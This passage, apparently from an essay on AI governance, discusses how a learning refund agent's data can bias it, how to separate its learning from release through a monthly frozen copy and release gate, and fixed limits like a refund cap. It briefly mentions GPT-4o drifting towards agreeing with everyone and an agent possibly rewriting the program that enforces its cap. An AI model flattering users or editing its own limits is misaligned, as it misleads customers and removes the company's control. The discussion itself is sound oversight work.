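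Learning can also make the agent's records less useful. If the courier investigates only paid claims, the agent finds out when it paid a false claim but never when it refused an honest one, so it may become steadily stricter without any sign of error in its data. If it learns from customers' ratings instead, it may drift towards paying everyone, much as GPT-4o did towards agreeing with everyone. The EU AI Act requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, but lets them choose the method.

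The simplest solution is to separate learning from release. The agent's notes accumulate in a copy that doesn't serve customers, and once a month the company freezes that copy and sends it through the release gate like any other candidate. This makes the agent adapt more slowly, which could be costly when fraudsters change their methods every week. If the company can't accept that delay, it can certify limits that hold whatever the agent learns. The cap on refunds is one such limit, as long as the agent can't rewrite the program that enforces it.

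A predetermined plan is easier to write for scheduled retraining than for open-ended learning. The X-ray company can specify in advance which images it will add and which test the result must pass, but the refund company can't predict what its agent will conclude from a million customers' messages. Qi and colleagues list self-evolving agents among the field's open challenges.
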